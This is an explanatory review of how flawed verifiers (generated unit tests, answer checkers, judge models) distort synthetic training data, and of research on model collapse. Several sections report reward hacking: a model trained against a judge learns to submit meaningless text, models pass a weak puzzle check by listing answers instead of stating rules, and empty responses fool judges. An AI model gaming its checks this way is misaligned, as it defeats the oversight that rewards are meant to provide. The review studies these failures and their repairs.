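Expert review is too expensive for most training data, so developers rely on unit tests, answer keys and judge models for nearly all of it. When these checks wrongly reject good examples, the errors are easier to overlook than false acceptances because nobody looks at the discarded examples again. False rejections also change what the student model learns.

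### Code: when a model writes the tests

Developers who use a model to invent programming problems also need tests for them, and often have a model write those too. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025) examines how such tests shape the training data. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the problems, tests and solutions. The researchers then fine-tuned Command 7B, a base model from Cohere, on 70,000 of the solutions plus 70,000 public examples of competition-style code and a few other tasks. They trained each version three times and averaged its scores on six sets of programming problems, where the score is the percentage of problems the fine-tuned model solves at the first attempt.

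Programmers reviewed the tests for 300 Python samples, 200 that had passed and 100 that had failed. They judged 53.6% of the test sets correct but incomplete, and 21% correct and complete. Incomplete tests let wrong programs through. For example, if the tests for a sorting program never include a repeated number, a program that deletes duplicates will pass.

The programmers then wrote their own tests. Of the solutions that had failed the generated tests, 49% passed the junior programmers' tests. Some of these may still be wrong, since a person's tests can miss errors too. But the generated tests and the experts' tests agreed barely more often than chance. Their agreement score was 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score between junior and senior programmers was 0.77.

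Adding more tests of the same kind did not solve the problem. Requiring a solution to pass two tests instead of one raised the student's score by 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. Judging by a model's difficulty ratings of the remaining problems, the stricter filters had removed mostly hard ones.

Faulty tests could produce this bias. Suppose 10% of generated tests are wrong for an easy problem and 30% for a hard one, and a correct solution fails every wrong test. If the faults are independent, a correct solution passes all four tests 66% of the time on the easy problem (0.9⁴) but only 24% on the hard one (0.7⁴). Losing hard problems hurts performance. A student model trained on 40% hard and 20% easy problems scored 6 points higher than one trained on the reverse proportions, even though both training sets included solutions that had passed only 60% of their tests.

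Better tests helped more than additional ones. Gureja and colleagues compared three ways of asking a model for tests:

- In the minimal version, the model saw only the problem.
- In the structured version, it also saw a candidate solution and the existing tests, and had to cover edge cases that those tests missed.
- In the contrastive version, it saw several candidate solutions and had to write tests that at least one of them would fail.

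Structured tests raised the student's score by 3 points over minimal ones, and contrastive tests added another point.

Good tests also made it possible to relax the pass mark. In most programming languages, the best student models came from setting the pass mark at 60% to 80% of the tests rather than 100%. On one difficult benchmark, lowering it to 70% raised the score by a point with structured tests but reduced it by half a point with minimal ones. A solution that passes most of a demanding set of tests may be nearly right, or may have failed only a faulty test, but passing most of a weak set is much weaker evidence that a solution is close to correct.

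Two judge models, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each picked one solution per problem without running any code. The student model trained on each judge's picks scored about the same as the one trained on solutions selected by structured tests. Yet each judge's picks overlapped with the tests' selection by only about a third, so quite different subsets of the data can be about equally useful.

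Gureja and colleagues conclude that developers should make verification less rigid but cannot do without it, even though it discards many right solutions. To test whether correctness matters, they collected two solutions to each of about 41,000 problems. The better solutions passed 85% of their tests on average and the worse ones 5%. The student trained on the better solutions scored 3 points higher. This is the paper's cleanest evidence, because most of its other comparisons changed the mix of problems along with the filter. The gap is small, perhaps because students can still learn something from wrong solutions and because both students also trained on the public code.

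### Mathematics: strict rules and lenient judges

Programs that compare a maths answer with a key rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used programs of this kind on a reasoning model's answers. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but on average they accepted only 86% of the right answers. On one difficult collection of problems, that figure fell to 78%.

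They also rejected more right answers from stronger generators, which solve harder problems whose answers can take more forms. Iyengar found that unit tests accepted more of a stronger generator's wrong programs. As a generator improves, a fixed check can therefore reject more right answers or accept more wrong ones. Li and colleagues recommend that anyone who calls a dataset correct state which verifier and version checked it, and how that verifier is known to fail.

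In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model answer more than 250,000 maths problems four times each. A rule-based program rejected about 226,000 answers that were in the required format, but two language models both marked 87,000 of these (38.5%) as right. People checked 200 of the 87,000 and found that all but one were right. The 38.5% is higher than the 14% implied by Huang and colleagues' average partly because it is a share of the rejected answers, while the 14% is a share of the right answers.

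Many of the false rejections came from differences in wording. One question was whether a slow clock or a stopped one shows the correct time more often. The answer key was "A stopped clock shows the correct time more often", and the program rejected the answer "stopped". The share of rejected answers that were right varied between problem sets, and in one set of Chinese school problems it was more than half.

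A judge model can recognise when two answers mean the same thing, but it can also accept a response that contains no answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, the correct answer and a "response" that was only a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. Across ten such responses on a set of questions from many subjects, Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) accepted 66% and Qwen2.5 (72 billion) accepted 51%. The 7-billion version of Qwen2.5 accepted only 9%, so a larger judge was not always safer. GPT-4o accepted 10%, and OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted less than 1%. Having the judge reason first, or taking the majority of several verdicts, did not reliably help.

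Ordinary attempts to solve a problem are seldom empty, so these rates are a poor guide to how well the judges would filter them. The rates matter much more when training rewards whatever the judge accepts.

### Right answers with invalid reasoning

Invalid reasoning can pass even a perfect answer check, as the solution that crossed out the sixes did. How often this happens is hard to measure in ordinary text, so *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used school-style word problems generated by a program. The program records which quantities each step needs, so it can check every step of a solution. The researchers trained a very small language model (124 million parameters) only on valid solutions with up to 15 operations, then gave it 4,096 new problems at each level of difficulty.

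| Operations needed | Right answers | Right answers with invalid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) |

An answer key would have kept all 2,376 solutions in the last row, including 750 with invalid reasoning. Checking form and arithmetic as well would have removed 366 of those 750, nearly all because the program could not parse them. None contained an arithmetic error. The other 384 (51.2%) passed both checks and failed only when the program compared them with the problem, almost always because a step used the wrong quantity. For example, a solution might add the number of manatees in a marsh instead of the number of salivary glands in a manatee. If both numbers are 21, the total is still right. After the answer, form and arithmetic checks, 19% of the remaining solutions would still have had invalid reasoning.

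The 31.6% probably overstates the problem for ordinary mathematics. Every answer here is a whole number from 0 to 22, so a faulty solution can easily get the right answer by luck. Always answering zero would score about 15%. Puduppully and colleagues also warn against applying results from such a small model directly to frontier systems. The increase with difficulty is more worrying, because developers often choose the problems that are hardest for their model.

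### Why training against a check makes its errors grow

Training a generator changes which wrong answers it produces, and so changes the verifier's false acceptance rate. Suppose 20% of a generator's answers are right, 1% are wrong in a way the verifier always accepts, and 79% are wrong in ways it always rejects. The verifier then accepts one in 80 wrong answers, and 95% of the answers it keeps are right.

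If retraining makes the generator reproduce exactly the mixture that the check kept, about 5% of its new answers are wrong, and the check accepts all of them. The check's false acceptance rate has risen from 1.25% to 100%, although nobody has changed the check. The effect is larger on hard problems. If only 0.1% of the original answers had been right, the undetectable errors would have made up 91% of the answers kept after one round.

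Reinforcement learning, which repeats this selection at every step, can also spread reward hacking from one problem to another. If the same kind of bad output passes the check on many problems, rewarding it on some makes the model more likely to produce it on the others.

In a maths experiment by Huang and colleagues, a rule-based program checked each answer, and a small judge model rechecked those it rejected. The researchers had fine-tuned the judge to make it more accurate. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had not accepted, fine-tuning raised the share of the judge's acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%, and the share of right answers it accepted from 49% to 62%. For about 450 training iterations, the rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts on the same answers. Then the rewards surged, and by the end GPT-4o was accepting far fewer answers. The model being trained had begun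 to submit meaningless text that the judge accepted.

The model's best average score on maths tests was 55.6% with the fine-tuned judge, 57.3% with the judge before fine-tuning, and 55.0% with rules alone supplying the reward. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers therefore poorly predicted how well it would work as a source of reward. A different judge, which gave its verdict without writing out its reasoning, stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts throughout training.

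In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) compared a weak and a strict check on logic puzzles. The model had to state a general rule explaining why some trains travel east, such as that they carry a red car. The weak check tested only whether the rule classified the given trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. The strict check renamed the trains first, which made such lists fail. The researchers trained two copies of one model, one with each check. With the weak check, the share of answers that passed without stating a real rule began to rise midway through training and kept rising. With the strict check, it stayed near zero.

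Training does not always amplify a check's errors. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two rival accounts in the research, one in which reinforcement learning tolerates false acceptances and another in which it amplifies them. The difference depends partly on whether the errors are random. If a verifier occasionally accepts a wrong answer by chance, the effect tends to average out over many attempts. A faulty test that accepts the same wrong program every time keeps rewarding it.

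But even consistent errors did little harm in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang trained small code models on 250 Python tasks, rewarding some runs with the original tests, about three per task, and others with a separate set of about 105 per task. The original tests inflated the rewards by 8.37 points. In the main model family, about 48% of the rewarded programs that failed the larger set were really wrong, and the rest included cases where the tests were at fault. Yet after 400 steps, the two groups differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks. The share of falsely rewarded programs did not grow over those steps, or when Zhang trained for twice as long.

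The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and the models had made the same mistakes before training. Unlike the models in the maths and train experiments, they may have had no single trick to reuse across tasks. Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for stronger models.

### What repairs cost

A developer cannot find these errors from the rewards, because a falsely accepted answer earns the same reward as a correct one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete training record is sometimes not enough to determine the true success rate. Its proposed correction uses an independent audit of some responses.

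Looking for the verifier's faults before training can be cheaper. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, or feeding it many unusual inputs to expose its defects. Zhang drew 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count predicted well on which tasks training would later reward wrong programs, with a correlation of 0.80. A developer could therefore write better tests only for the tasks that need them.

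The table compares the repairs that researchers have measured. "Points" are percentage points.

| Repair | Added cost | Effect on the check's errors | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small judge rereads rejected maths answers (Xu and colleagues) | 6% more computation during training | No figure | Average score up from 51.8% to 54.5% |
| Small judge that reasons first rereads them (Huang and colleagues) | 25.7% more training time | Accepts about 3 points more of the right answers | Average score up from 55.0% to 57.3% |
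| Judge trains on extra examples of empty responses (Zhao and colleagues) | 20,000 examples, added to 160,000 | Accepts almost no empty responses | No figure |
| Structured tests replace minimal ones (Gureja and colleagues) | At least one more model call per problem | No figure | Score up by 3 points |
| About 105 tests per task replace three (Zhang) | 34 times as many tests | Removes the 8.37 points of inflated reward | Score up by 0.2 points |

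Rereading only the rejected answers limits the extra computation, and it is especially useful early in training. The training method learns nothing from a problem when all of the model's attempts receive the same reward. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, the rule-based program found no right answer among eight attempts on about half of the problems, while language models checking the attempts found none on only 35%. When the small judge wrote out an analysis before its verdict, training took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7, with similar results. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) points out that a second model also takes up memory during training.

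A judge that rereads only the answers the rules rejected can restore right answers, but it can't remove wrong answers that the rules accepted. It also adds another check that the generator can exploit. The judge that accepted meaningless text in the maths experiment was used this way. Removing wrong answers requires a second check on the accepted answers, and that check will also reject some right ones.

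The retrained judge from Zhao and colleagues still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers, so it wasn't catching empty responses just by rejecting more of everything. The extra training examples also took few resources to produce, since a small model wrote them and the researchers kept only the first sentence of each response. But these examples teach the judge to reject only one kind of trick. If the generator starts producing another, the developer has to collect new examples and retrain the judge.

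## What happens when unverified output trains the next models?

A lot of generated text goes into training without any check. People publish it on the web, developers collect it along with human writing, and a new model is trained on it. That model's output can also reach the web and become training data for the next one. Repeating this over several generations can cause model collapse. Researchers disagree about how serious the danger is, partly because they use the term to mean different things.

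### How rare cases disappear

Suppose 1% of human stories mention a heron, and a model that has learned this share exactly writes 100 stories. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions a heron (0.99¹⁰⁰). In that case, a second model that copies the frequencies in those stories will never mention herons, and neither will any model trained only on its output. If two of the stories mention herons, the second model's share is 2%, and later rounds can raise or lower it.

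*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that if each model in a chain learns only from the previous model's output and copies its frequencies perfectly, the chain always ends up repeating a single outcome. The chance that a particular outcome is the one that remains equals its share of the original data. A language model never gives a word a probability of exactly zero, so it loses outcomes more gradually.

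A larger dataset makes common cases less likely to disappear. Among 10,000 stories, herons are almost certain to appear. But something expected to appear only once in the whole dataset still has about a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round, however large the dataset is.

The same thing happens to a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes adult heights. Suppose the true average is 170 cm and the standard deviation is 10 cm. Someone measures 100 people, fits a curve to the measurements, draws 100 new heights from the curve, fits another curve to those, and so on. The usual maximum-likelihood fit sets the variance (the square of the standard deviation) to the average squared distance from the sample's own average. The sampled heights are slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so this estimate is too low by 1% on average. After 100 rounds, the expected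 variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

In a typical run, the variance falls even further, to about 13% of the original. The average is higher because a few runs have unusually wide curves. The centre of the curve also drifts by about 8 cm (root mean square) after 100 rounds.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the 1% bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that the actual variance still goes to zero with certainty. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves only 99% of the original variance, so it shrinks in the long run. The proof also shows how fast the sample must grow to prevent this. Doubling it every round is enough, but adding 100 points every round only slows the decline.

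Shumailov and colleagues identify finite samples as the main source of error, but they also describe two others. A model may be unable to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps, or the training procedure may fail to find the best fit. *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth source, the way developers generate text. Common methods favour the most likely words, so even a perfect model would produce too little rare text.

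### The founding experiment

In their *Nature* study, Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model begins to lose rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied.

Their language-model experiment started by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuned model then read each block of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset the same size as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, continued this way to generation 9, and repeated the whole experiment five times.

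They measured the models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Fine-tuning on the real articles had cut it from 115 to 34. Later generations, trained without any real articles, still learned part of the task but predicted real text less well. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined an earlier version of the study and reported that perplexity rose at first, then fell back and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level.

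The decline is more obvious in the generated text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, generation 0 continued with a slightly confused account of church architecture. Generation 5 produced a long list of languages. Generation 9 wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The later models mostly produced text to which the first model would have assigned a very high probability, along with some that it would never have produced.

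In a second version, every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance declined only slightly. But these models made ten passes through their training data instead of five, so the original data may not account for the whole difference.

The models also generated text with beam search, which follows several possible continuations at once and keeps the most likely ones. This removes unusual text in every round, so it probably caused part of the decline. A penalty on repeated phrases did not help and roughly doubled the perplexity.

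### Replacing old data or adding to it

The main objection is that each new dataset replaced the previous one in the first version of the *Nature* experiment, whereas new pages on the web appear beside old ones. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared replacing data with accumulating it.

The difference is easiest to see in linear regression, where the mathematics can be solved exactly. The first model learns a linear rule from T real examples with d inputs each, whose answers contain random noise of variance σ². It then generates T new answers with the same amount of noise, and the next model learns from those. Let E be the first model's expected error:

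E = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

Earlier work had shown that, if each dataset replaces the last, the error after n rounds is n × E. Every round adds fresh noise, and nothing removes the old noise. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that, if the datasets accumulate, the error is

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The data added in round i makes up only 1/i of the total at that point, so its noise shifts the fitted rule by 1/i as much as it would if the model were trained on that data alone, and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum of these 1/i² factors never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds are run.

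Accumulation also gives later models more data, so a third arrangement replaces the old dataset each time with a new one as large as the accumulated total. The error still grows without limit, but slowly. The table shows the error as a multiple of E.

| Rounds | Replace | Replace with ever larger datasets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

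Small language models behaved similarly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained sequences of them from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The next table gives the loss on held-out stories, which is lower when the model predicts them better. Lowering the sampling temperature makes a model choose likely words more often.

| Model | First model | Fourth, accumulating | Fourth, replacing |
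|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| The same, at low temperature | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |

By the tenth model, replacing the data had raised the GPT-2 loss to 2.91 at normal temperature and 9.85 at low temperature. The difference supports the suspicion that favouring likely text, as beam search does, makes collapse much worse.

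The loss fell slightly when data accumulated, but that does not mean the synthetic stories were as good as the originals. In a test on a fifth of TinyStories, the first model's loss was 2.56 after one pass through the data. Adding three rounds of synthetic stories reduced it to 2.28, while making three passes through the original stories reduced it to 1.99. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment shows what happens when models drift from a fixed starting point other than human writing.

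Accumulation did not fully protect every kind of model. In a sequence of models that generated faces, error kept rising, though much more slowly than with replacement, and details such as glasses became rare or disappeared.

### Can 1% synthetic data do harm?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*. They studied a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data, and found that more data doesn't always make the model better, even when only 1% of it is synthetic.

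In their simplest case, again linear regression, let r be the synthetic share of n examples, and let c² measure how far the rule behind the synthetic answers departs from the true one. When there are many examples for each input, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + r²c²

The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second does not, because a larger sample with the same synthetic share contains the same systematic mistake. If c² stays above zero, the second term disappears only as the synthetic share falls towards zero.

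Suppose there are 100 inputs, and σ² and c² both equal 1. With 10,000 examples, the first term is 0.01, and 1% synthetic data adds a floor of only 0.0001. The first term falls to that size only at a million examples. If half the data is synthetic, the floor is 0.25, which is 25 times the first term at 10,000 examples. So the "1%" result is correct, but the harm depends on the square of the synthetic share and on the quality of the synthetic data.

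Giving the synthetic examples less weight does not solve the problem, because the best weight for them approaches zero as the dataset grows. Larger models often degraded more, although the theory predicts that they can degrade less than smaller ones when they are very large relative to their dataset.

In experiments on images of handwritten digits, improvement slowed and then stopped as the synthetic share rose. The evidence from language models is weaker. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on mixtures of existing stories and stories generated by another such model. They found that moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed improvement. They expect improvement would eventually stop, but they did not observe this.

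These results are consistent with the bound of 1.64, because the two studies make different comparisons. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compare later models with the first one. After ten rounds of accumulation, a model has ten times as much data as the first and 1.55 times its error. If all that data had been real, the error would have fallen to about a tenth of the first model's. The synthetic data was therefore a very poor substitute for more real data, although it did not ruin the model.

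### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, some explicit and others implied by the results. They fall into three groups:

- Error on real data rises catastrophically, rises at all compared with training on real data alone, or grows without limit from one round to the next.
- The model's output changes shape. Its variety may shrink towards nothing, whole categories may vanish or blur together, rare cases may disappear, or the model may produce things that would never occur in the real data.
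- Additional data improves the model at a different rate from the one that real data would lead developers to expect.

With accumulation, the error grows by up to 64%. This counts as collapse if any rise in error is enough, but not if the error has to grow without limit, which is the definition Gerstgrasser and colleagues use for their theory. Researchers have also drawn opposite conclusions from one graph of a face generator's error, which doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw it as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

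Definitions can shift within a paper too. The *Nature* study proves that repeatedly refitting a bell curve moves it ever further from the original. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows without limit because the curve's average wanders, not because rare cases disappear, although both happen.

Schaeffer and colleagues also estimate how long collapse would take. In the process that copies frequencies, the expected number of rounds before only one outcome remains is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by a measure of its variety. For a dataset as large and varied as the web, that would mean trillions of successive models. This is good evidence against predictions of total collapse, but it is of little use for predicting the loss of rare cases, which can vanish in the first round. They expect some rare material to be lost, though they don't know how much, and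 consider a catastrophic rise in error unlikely as long as real data remains in use.

Some of these researchers also worked on the accumulation study, so they are not neutral in the dispute. Their main point, that developers do not delete their old data each time they train a model, is still persuasive.

### Two remedies reported in 2026

*The internet is full of AI slop* (Caswell, June 2026) reported that tiny amounts of real human data may keep AI from degrading itself. The claim is based on *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025). *Physical Review Letters* published the study, according to King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism*.

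The study deals with exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve, and not with language models. One example is the Poisson model, which describes counts such as the number of calls a shop receives in an hour. If the model repeatedly learns from its own simulated counts, its estimate of the average eventually reaches zero and stays there. Jangjoo and colleagues proved that adding a single real observation can prevent this, even if the model generates an enormous number of simulated ones in each round.

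That result is less surprising than it sounds, because more simulated data makes the random error in each round smaller, and a weaker pull towards the truth is then enough to counteract it. The "single data point" also has to be new in every round.

A model that avoids collapse in this sense can still be inaccurate. Suppose the true average is 5 calls an hour. With one real observation per round, the study's formula implies that the estimate will average 5, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. With 100 real observations per round, the standard deviation would be about 0.16. Jangjoo and colleagues also caution that large neural networks work under very different conditions from their models. The study gives no basis for thinking that a handful of human documents would protect a language model.

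*ForTIFAI*, a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that first appeared in 2025, introduced a training method that let models tolerate more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse, as Parker described in September 2026 in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*. The method is based on the observation that a model is unusually confident about text it wrote itself. During training, it ignores every token to which the model already gives a probability above some threshold, such as 90%, so the tokens that are harder to predict have more influence.

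Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested it mainly on a Llama model and a Gemma model, each with about a billion parameters. In each of six stages, the latest model rewrote all the earlier training text, and the researchers added new human text. The share of human text fell from 100% to about 15%. They then tested whether the model could tell true statements from false ones about the oldest portion of text, which had been rewritten the most times.

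The figure of 2.3 is the ratio of how long the new method lasted to how long ordinary training lasted before accuracy on this test fell below 75% (guessing would score 50%). In the one Llama model behind this figure, ordinary training fell below 75% between the first and second generations, and the new method did so after three. The paper's conclusion gives the ratio as 1.7.

Scores on a wider set of tests are less impressive. When the Llama model trained on Wikipedia text, the new method was 1.9 points ahead before any synthetic data entered the training and 1.7 points ahead after five rounds. On those tests, the method looks more like a slightly better way to train than a defence against collapse. All the synthetic text also came from the model being trained, whereas a web page may come from any of dozens of models. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) found that a related method left a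 model underconfident, though a simple adjustment largely corrected this.

### How much of the web is machine-written?

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran about 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, through Open Pangram, a model that detects AI writing. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was over a third. The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026) gives more exact figures of 9.6% and 35%.

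False alarms probably explain little of this, because the detector flagged only about 1% of .com pages in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT. That rate doesn't measure how much AI writing the detector misses.

Together, the two figures suggest that roughly a quarter of the pages in the sample date from after ChatGPT's release. Old pages therefore remain as new ones are added, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues assumed, and they still make up most of the web. But a developer who wants recent information has to draw on the part where AI writing is common. In early 2026, the share of AI writing was about 9% on .com pages, 5% on .org pages and 1% on .edu and .gov pages.

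Synthetic text can make up a different share of training data than of web pages, because developers select what they collect and deliberately add synthetic text, as with Trinity Large.

### What remedies without a verifier cost

Filtering generated data is one defence against collapse, but a developer can also limit the damage without judging whether any example is right.

Keeping old data is the cheapest option. A collection of 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for Llama 3, is roughly 60 terabytes of plain text. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing it would cost about $1,200 a month. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading AI companies already have such collections. Newcomers can obtain much of the same material from the Common Crawl archive that Pew used, which goes back to before ChatGPT. This weakens the concern of Shumailov and colleagues that early developers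 would have a lasting advantage.

Training on the old data costs more than storing it. If a developer keeps everything and adds a new dataset of equal size each round, the tenth model needs ten times as much training as the first. The developer can instead train each model on a fixed-size sample of everything collected so far. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the error then appears to stabilise, but nobody had proved that it must. Old data can preserve variety, but it contains nothing about recent events, so it cannot keep a model up to date.

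New human writing solves that problem at a far higher price. Suppose a professional earns $50 an hour, about the average wage in the GDPval study, and needs two hours to write 1,000 words, or about 1,300 tokens. A billion tokens would cost about $77 million, and a trillion would cost $77 billion. Commissioned writing is therefore realistic for fine-tuning but not for most of pre-training. Licensing existing text should be cheaper, since the work is already done. In either case, the buyer needs some assurance that the writers did not use a model.

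A developer can also try to detect machine-written text and remove it. Under the earlier assumptions about chip speed and price, a detector with a billion parameters could process 6.5 trillion tokens for about $36,000, far less than commissioning new text would cost. How well this works depends on how many AI pages the detector misses.

Suppose 35% of recent pages are machine-written, and a detector misses 10% of them while wrongly removing 1% of the human pages. About 5% of the remaining pages would be machine-written. If the formula from Dohmatob and colleagues applied and the missed pages were no worse than the ones it caught, the error floor would fall to about 2% of its previous level. If the detector instead missed half the machine-written pages, they would make up about 21% of what remained, and the floor would fall only to about 37% of its previous level.

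Watermarks, hidden patterns that a generator puts into its text, could make detection more reliable, but Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues note that few developers use them. Even a perfect detector would identify only a text's source. Filtering with it would keep people's mistaken proofs and remove all proofs by models, including the correct ones, so it is of no use to a developer who wants to train on good synthetic data.

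## How good must a verifier be to prevent model collapse?

A verifier can make mistakes and still prevent the decline that unfiltered data causes. The number of mistakes it can make depends on how often the generator is wrong and how many rounds of retraining follow. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) worked out an exact limit for a single round. They define a model as collapsed if it was trained on generated data and performs worse than the generator, a much milder condition than losing nearly all variety.

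### The breakdown point

Their proof covers tasks with two possible labels, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. A generator labels the examples and gets a share p of them wrong. A verifier keeps a share φ of the right labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones, and a simple linear model trains on the labels that remain. As the number of examples grows without limit, the result depends only on whether p is below a breakdown point:

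p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

The student makes the same decisions as the best possible classifier if p is below p*, and the opposite decision every time if p is above p*.

The condition p < p* is the same as pψ < (1 − p)φ. The left side is the share of all outputs that are wrong and kept, and the right side is the share that are right and kept. So the student succeeds if precision, the share of kept labels that are right, is above 50%. When there are only two possible labels and most of the kept ones are wrong, the student learns to swap the two.

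Without filtering, p* is 0.5. With an oracle verifier, which keeps no wrong labels, p* is 1, so any generator that is sometimes right is good enough. The invented program that kept 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones has a p* of 0.95. That is high enough for the easier task, where the generator was wrong 70% of the time, but not for the harder one, where it was wrong 98% of the time. The judge models that Iyengar tested on competition maths accepted about half of the wrong answers and have a p* of only 0.65.

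The breakdown point p* depends only on the ratio of ψ to φ, so it doesn't reflect how many right labels the verifier discards. A verifier that keeps all the right labels and 10% of the wrong ones has a p* of 0.91, and so does one that keeps 1% of the right labels and 0.1% of the wrong ones. But getting the same number of right labels from the second verifier takes 100 times as many generated examples.

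The breakdown point assumes unlimited data, so a verifier that only just clears it may be useless in practice. Suppose a student sees many labels for the same kind of review and adopts the most common one. If 51% of the labels are right, it needs about 10,000 of them to have a 98% chance of choosing correctly. If 89% are right, as on the easier task, it needs only five.

Yi and colleagues object that the theory treats errors as random noise on the labels, but a real generator's errors depend on the input. For example, a model that always labels sarcasm as praise could pass that error on to the student even if 95% of the kept labels were right.

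### A test with more than two answers

Feng and colleagues then tried a task with a huge number of possible answers. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, reads a 5 × 5 matrix (a grid of numbers) and predicts its five eigenvalues, which describe how the matrix stretches space. They trained the generator on 200,000 solved examples. In the main tests, a prediction counted as right if its total error was under 1%.

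The generator's most probable answer was often wrong even when another of its answers was right. When it generated 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the most probable candidate was right only 19.2% of the time. A single answer, generated by taking the most likely token at each step, was right 20.2% of the time. Selecting among candidates by the model's own probabilities therefore used far more compute without improving accuracy.

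The researchers built verifiers that kept every right answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones, ranging from none to all. They then trained new models from scratch on up to 10 million of the examples each verifier kept. Without filtering, even 10 million examples, 50 times the generator's own training set, produced a model worse than the generator. With the oracle verifier, which kept no wrong answers, accuracy nearly doubled. Feng and colleagues' conference poster describes a run in which they generated 12 million answers and kept the roughly 20% with errors under 1%. The new model got 95% of answers within a looser 2% tolerance, compared with 67% for the generator.

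The new models began to beat the generator when p* reached about 0.65. Feng and colleagues describe this as close to the generator's error rate, as their theory predicts, but at the 1% tolerance the generator was wrong about 80% of the time. A p* of 0.65 means the verifier kept 54% of the wrong answers, so only about 32% of the answers it kept were right. The new models beat the generator even though most of their training answers were wrong, probably because many of the wrong answers were near misses that were still useful for training. The breakdown point ranked the verifiers in the correct order, but it did not predict how good a verifier had to be.

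The result also depended on which model was trained. After training on a million answers, each the best of 50 candidates, a new model reached 84.0% at the 2% tolerance, while the generator itself rose only from 66% to 74.1%.

In this experiment the oracle compared each prediction with the true eigenvalues, which standard software computes almost instantly. The same software could have produced the training answers without a generator. The experiment is a clean test of how a verifier's errors affect training, but it does not show that filtering saves money.

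### The better summariser was not the better judge

News summaries are closer to the synthetic data that developers use. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2, with 7 billion parameters, on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 English news articles with professional summaries. This model then summarised every article in the collection, and the researchers trained new copies of Llama-2 on 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the results. They compared four ways of choosing which summaries to keep:

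- The oracle kept those with the highest Rouge-1 scores, which measure how many words a summary shares with the professional one.
- Llama-3, a newer model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the whole collection, kept the summaries that it found most predictable.
- The generator kept the summaries that it found most predictable itself.
- A random choice served as the baseline.

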